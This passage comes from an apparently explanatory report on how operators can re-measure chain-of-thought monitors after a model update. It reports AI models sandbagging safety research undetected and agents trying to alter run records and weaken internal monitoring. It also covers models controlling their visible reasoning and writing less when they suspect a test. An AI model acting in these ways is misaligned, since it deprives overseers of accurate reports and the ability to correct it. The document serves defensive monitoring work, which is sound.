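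Models followed users' instructions less often when they reasoned for longer, and slightly more often when OpenAI told them they were being monitored. OpenAI concluded that this ability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time. It acknowledged that following a user's instructions is only a stand-in for hiding a plan, and that it didn't know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low.

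The later evidence is less favourable but doesn't contradict the March result. AISI asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this without being asked.

In March, OpenAI found that one 7-billion-parameter model's control score fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics. In November, it found that reinforcement learning can increase control. Both can be true if the effect depends on what the training rewards, so an operator can't predict from the training method alone whether a model's reasoning will become easier or harder to monitor.

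The choice of provider may matter as much as the release date. Cheng reports that Gemini models generally control their reasoning better than OpenAI's, and that the older Gemini 3.1 Pro still scores higher on OpenAI's test of this ability than every current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test didn't exist yet. An operator who switched from an OpenAI model to Gemini 3.1 Pro would have got a model with much more control over what a monitor reads.

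Chain-of-thought monitoring still works best on long reasoning, which both OpenAI and AISI found the hardest for models to control. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. But the March study measured only whether models can shape their written reasoning, not whether they can work without it. Astra's mathematics results suggest that fewer tasks now require long written reasoning.

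### Misbehaviour that arrives with a new version

A new model can also misbehave in ways its predecessor didn't. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that its monitors mostly missed this. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially none of this behaviour. An operator who replaced Sol with Astra could have re-set every threshold correctly and still have had little protection against this underperformance.

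Suppose such a behaviour makes up 30% of a new model's harmful transcripts, and the example monitor scores those transcripts like harmless ones. It then flags 1% of them and 57% of the other harmful transcripts, for a TPR of about 40%. A test set built from the old model's misbehaviour would still give a TPR of 57%. Moving the threshold far enough to catch half of the transcripts with the new behaviour would also flag half of all harmless transcripts.

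Underperformance is particularly hard to catch one transcript at a time, because a deliberate failure can look just like an honest one. The evidence may appear only in success rates over many tasks. If a model completes a share p of one kind of task and q of a comparable kind, the number of tasks of each kind needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

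n ≈ 8 · [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]/(p − q)².

For success rates of 60% and 50%, that is about 390 tasks of each kind.

Existing monitors can catch some new behaviour. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI found that Astra agents had tried to alter records of their own runs and weaken the monitoring of internal workloads, but their reasoning remained transparent in these cases. A monitor that reads the reasoning might detect such attempts even if nobody anticipated them.

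Once an operator has found examples of a new behaviour, they can fix the monitor by describing the behaviour in its prompt or adding the examples to its training data. After either change, they have to calibrate the threshold again.

### Measuring detection after a change

An operator who wants to measure the TPR on a new model can get harmful cases from three sources, each with different gaps.

The first is a set of labelled test cases that the operator keeps secret to keep them out of models' training data. A prompt probe needs only stored harmful prompts, but a monitor that reads text needs tasks that give the model an opportunity to misbehave, and a reviewer has to judge whether it did. By the formula above, detecting a fall in TPR from 57% to 37% takes about 96 harmful transcripts from each model, and a fall to 47% takes nearly 400. If the new model misbehaves in 2% of runs, collecting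 96 harmful transcripts takes about 4,800 runs.

Past incidents are the second source. OpenAI tests its internal monitoring system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and red-teaming, in which people or models deliberately look for weaknesses. If a monitor reads text, replaying an old transcript can't show how it handles a new model's output, so the operator has to put the new model in the situation that led to the incident and let it act. The new model may behave well, which leaves the monitor's ability to catch its misbehaviour untested. Simulated attacks produce harmful transcripts more reliably, but the reasoning in them may be more explicit than in spontaneous misbehaviour.

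The third source is the traffic that the monitor did not flag. OpenAI also audits its current internal traffic, and for other operators such an audit is the only one of the three sources that can reveal harm nobody thought to test for. But missed cases are rare. In the first section's batch of 100,000 transcripts, the example monitor misses 43 harmful ones among about 98,900 it doesn't flag. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged transcripts will contain none of the 43 about 65% of the time. If reviewers find no harmful transcripts in the sample, the monitor could still have missed as many as about 300, and with 57 correct flags, its TPR could be as low as 16%.

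To find ten missed cases, reviewers would need to read about 23,000 transcripts, which would take roughly 1,900 hours at five minutes each. A second language model can do the first reading, but people have to confirm what it finds. Even if it wrongly reports only 0.1% of harmless transcripts, it would produce about 99 false reports from this batch, more than twice the number of real misses. If the second model reads the same reasoning as the monitor and has the same weaknesses, it will also miss many of the same cases, and the estimated TPR will be too high.

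Sampling more heavily just below the threshold makes better use of reviewers' time. About 31 of the 43 missed cases are among the roughly 8,260 transcripts that score within one standard deviation below the threshold. A sample of 1,000 from that group would contain nearly four harmful transcripts on average, compared with 0.4 in a sample of the same size from all unflagged traffic. The operator counts each one found as about 8.3 when estimating the total for the group. The rest of the traffic still needs a random sample, because a new kind of misbehaviour may score no higher than ordinary work.

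Developers could spare operators some of this work by publishing their own measurements. Davies and Bearman propose four indicators. Naturalness and faithfulness measure the quality of the chain of thought, while detection and uplift measure the effectiveness of monitoring. They found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all four. A developer's detection rate would still apply only to its own monitor and tests, but a large fall between two versions of the model would give operators a reason to check their own monitors.

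### When the model suspects a test

In any test that uses artificial tasks, the model may also suspect that it is being evaluated. In one of AISI's pre-deployment tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Considering the possibility is not the same as believing it, but suspicion can change what a monitor gets to read. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they knew they were being monitored.

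A monitor can look worse in a test than it is in real use if more of the test's harmful transcripts come from runs where the model is suspicious. Suppose the monitor catches 57% of harmful transcripts when the model is not suspicious and 20% when it is suspicious and writes less. If suspicious runs produce 90% of the harmful transcripts in the test but only 10% in real use, the monitor's TPR is 24% in the test and 53% in real use.

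The bias can also make the measured TPR too high. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, the monitor may have only honest mistakes to catch, and these may be easy to spot. The test then leaves out the deliberate misbehaviour that would occur in real use.

Comparisons between model versions can be misleading even if the test set stays the same. If the new model more often suspects that it is being tested, the monitor's TPR on the test set can differ between versions even when the monitor works equally well on both in real use. If suspicion also makes the model write shorter reasoning, its harmless transcripts may score lower in calibration than in real use, which would make the new threshold too low.

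One remedy is to separate the runs in which the model mentions being tested from those in which it doesn't. If a model mentions it as often as Mythos 5.2 does, only 4% of 500 harmful runs, or 20, would be in the second group. If the monitor caught 11 of those 20, the 95% interval for its TPR would run from about 32% to 77%. A model may also suspect a test without saying so.

More realistic tests are a better solution. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes deployment simulation among its methods. Tasks taken from real work, such as the employees' coding tasks OpenAI used to compare Astra with Sol, should give a model fewer clues that it is in a test. An operator can check this by comparing how often the model mentions being tested during test runs and in real traffic. If it does so in 96% of test runs and 5% of real ones, the operator should replace the test tasks before relying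 on the TPR measured on them.
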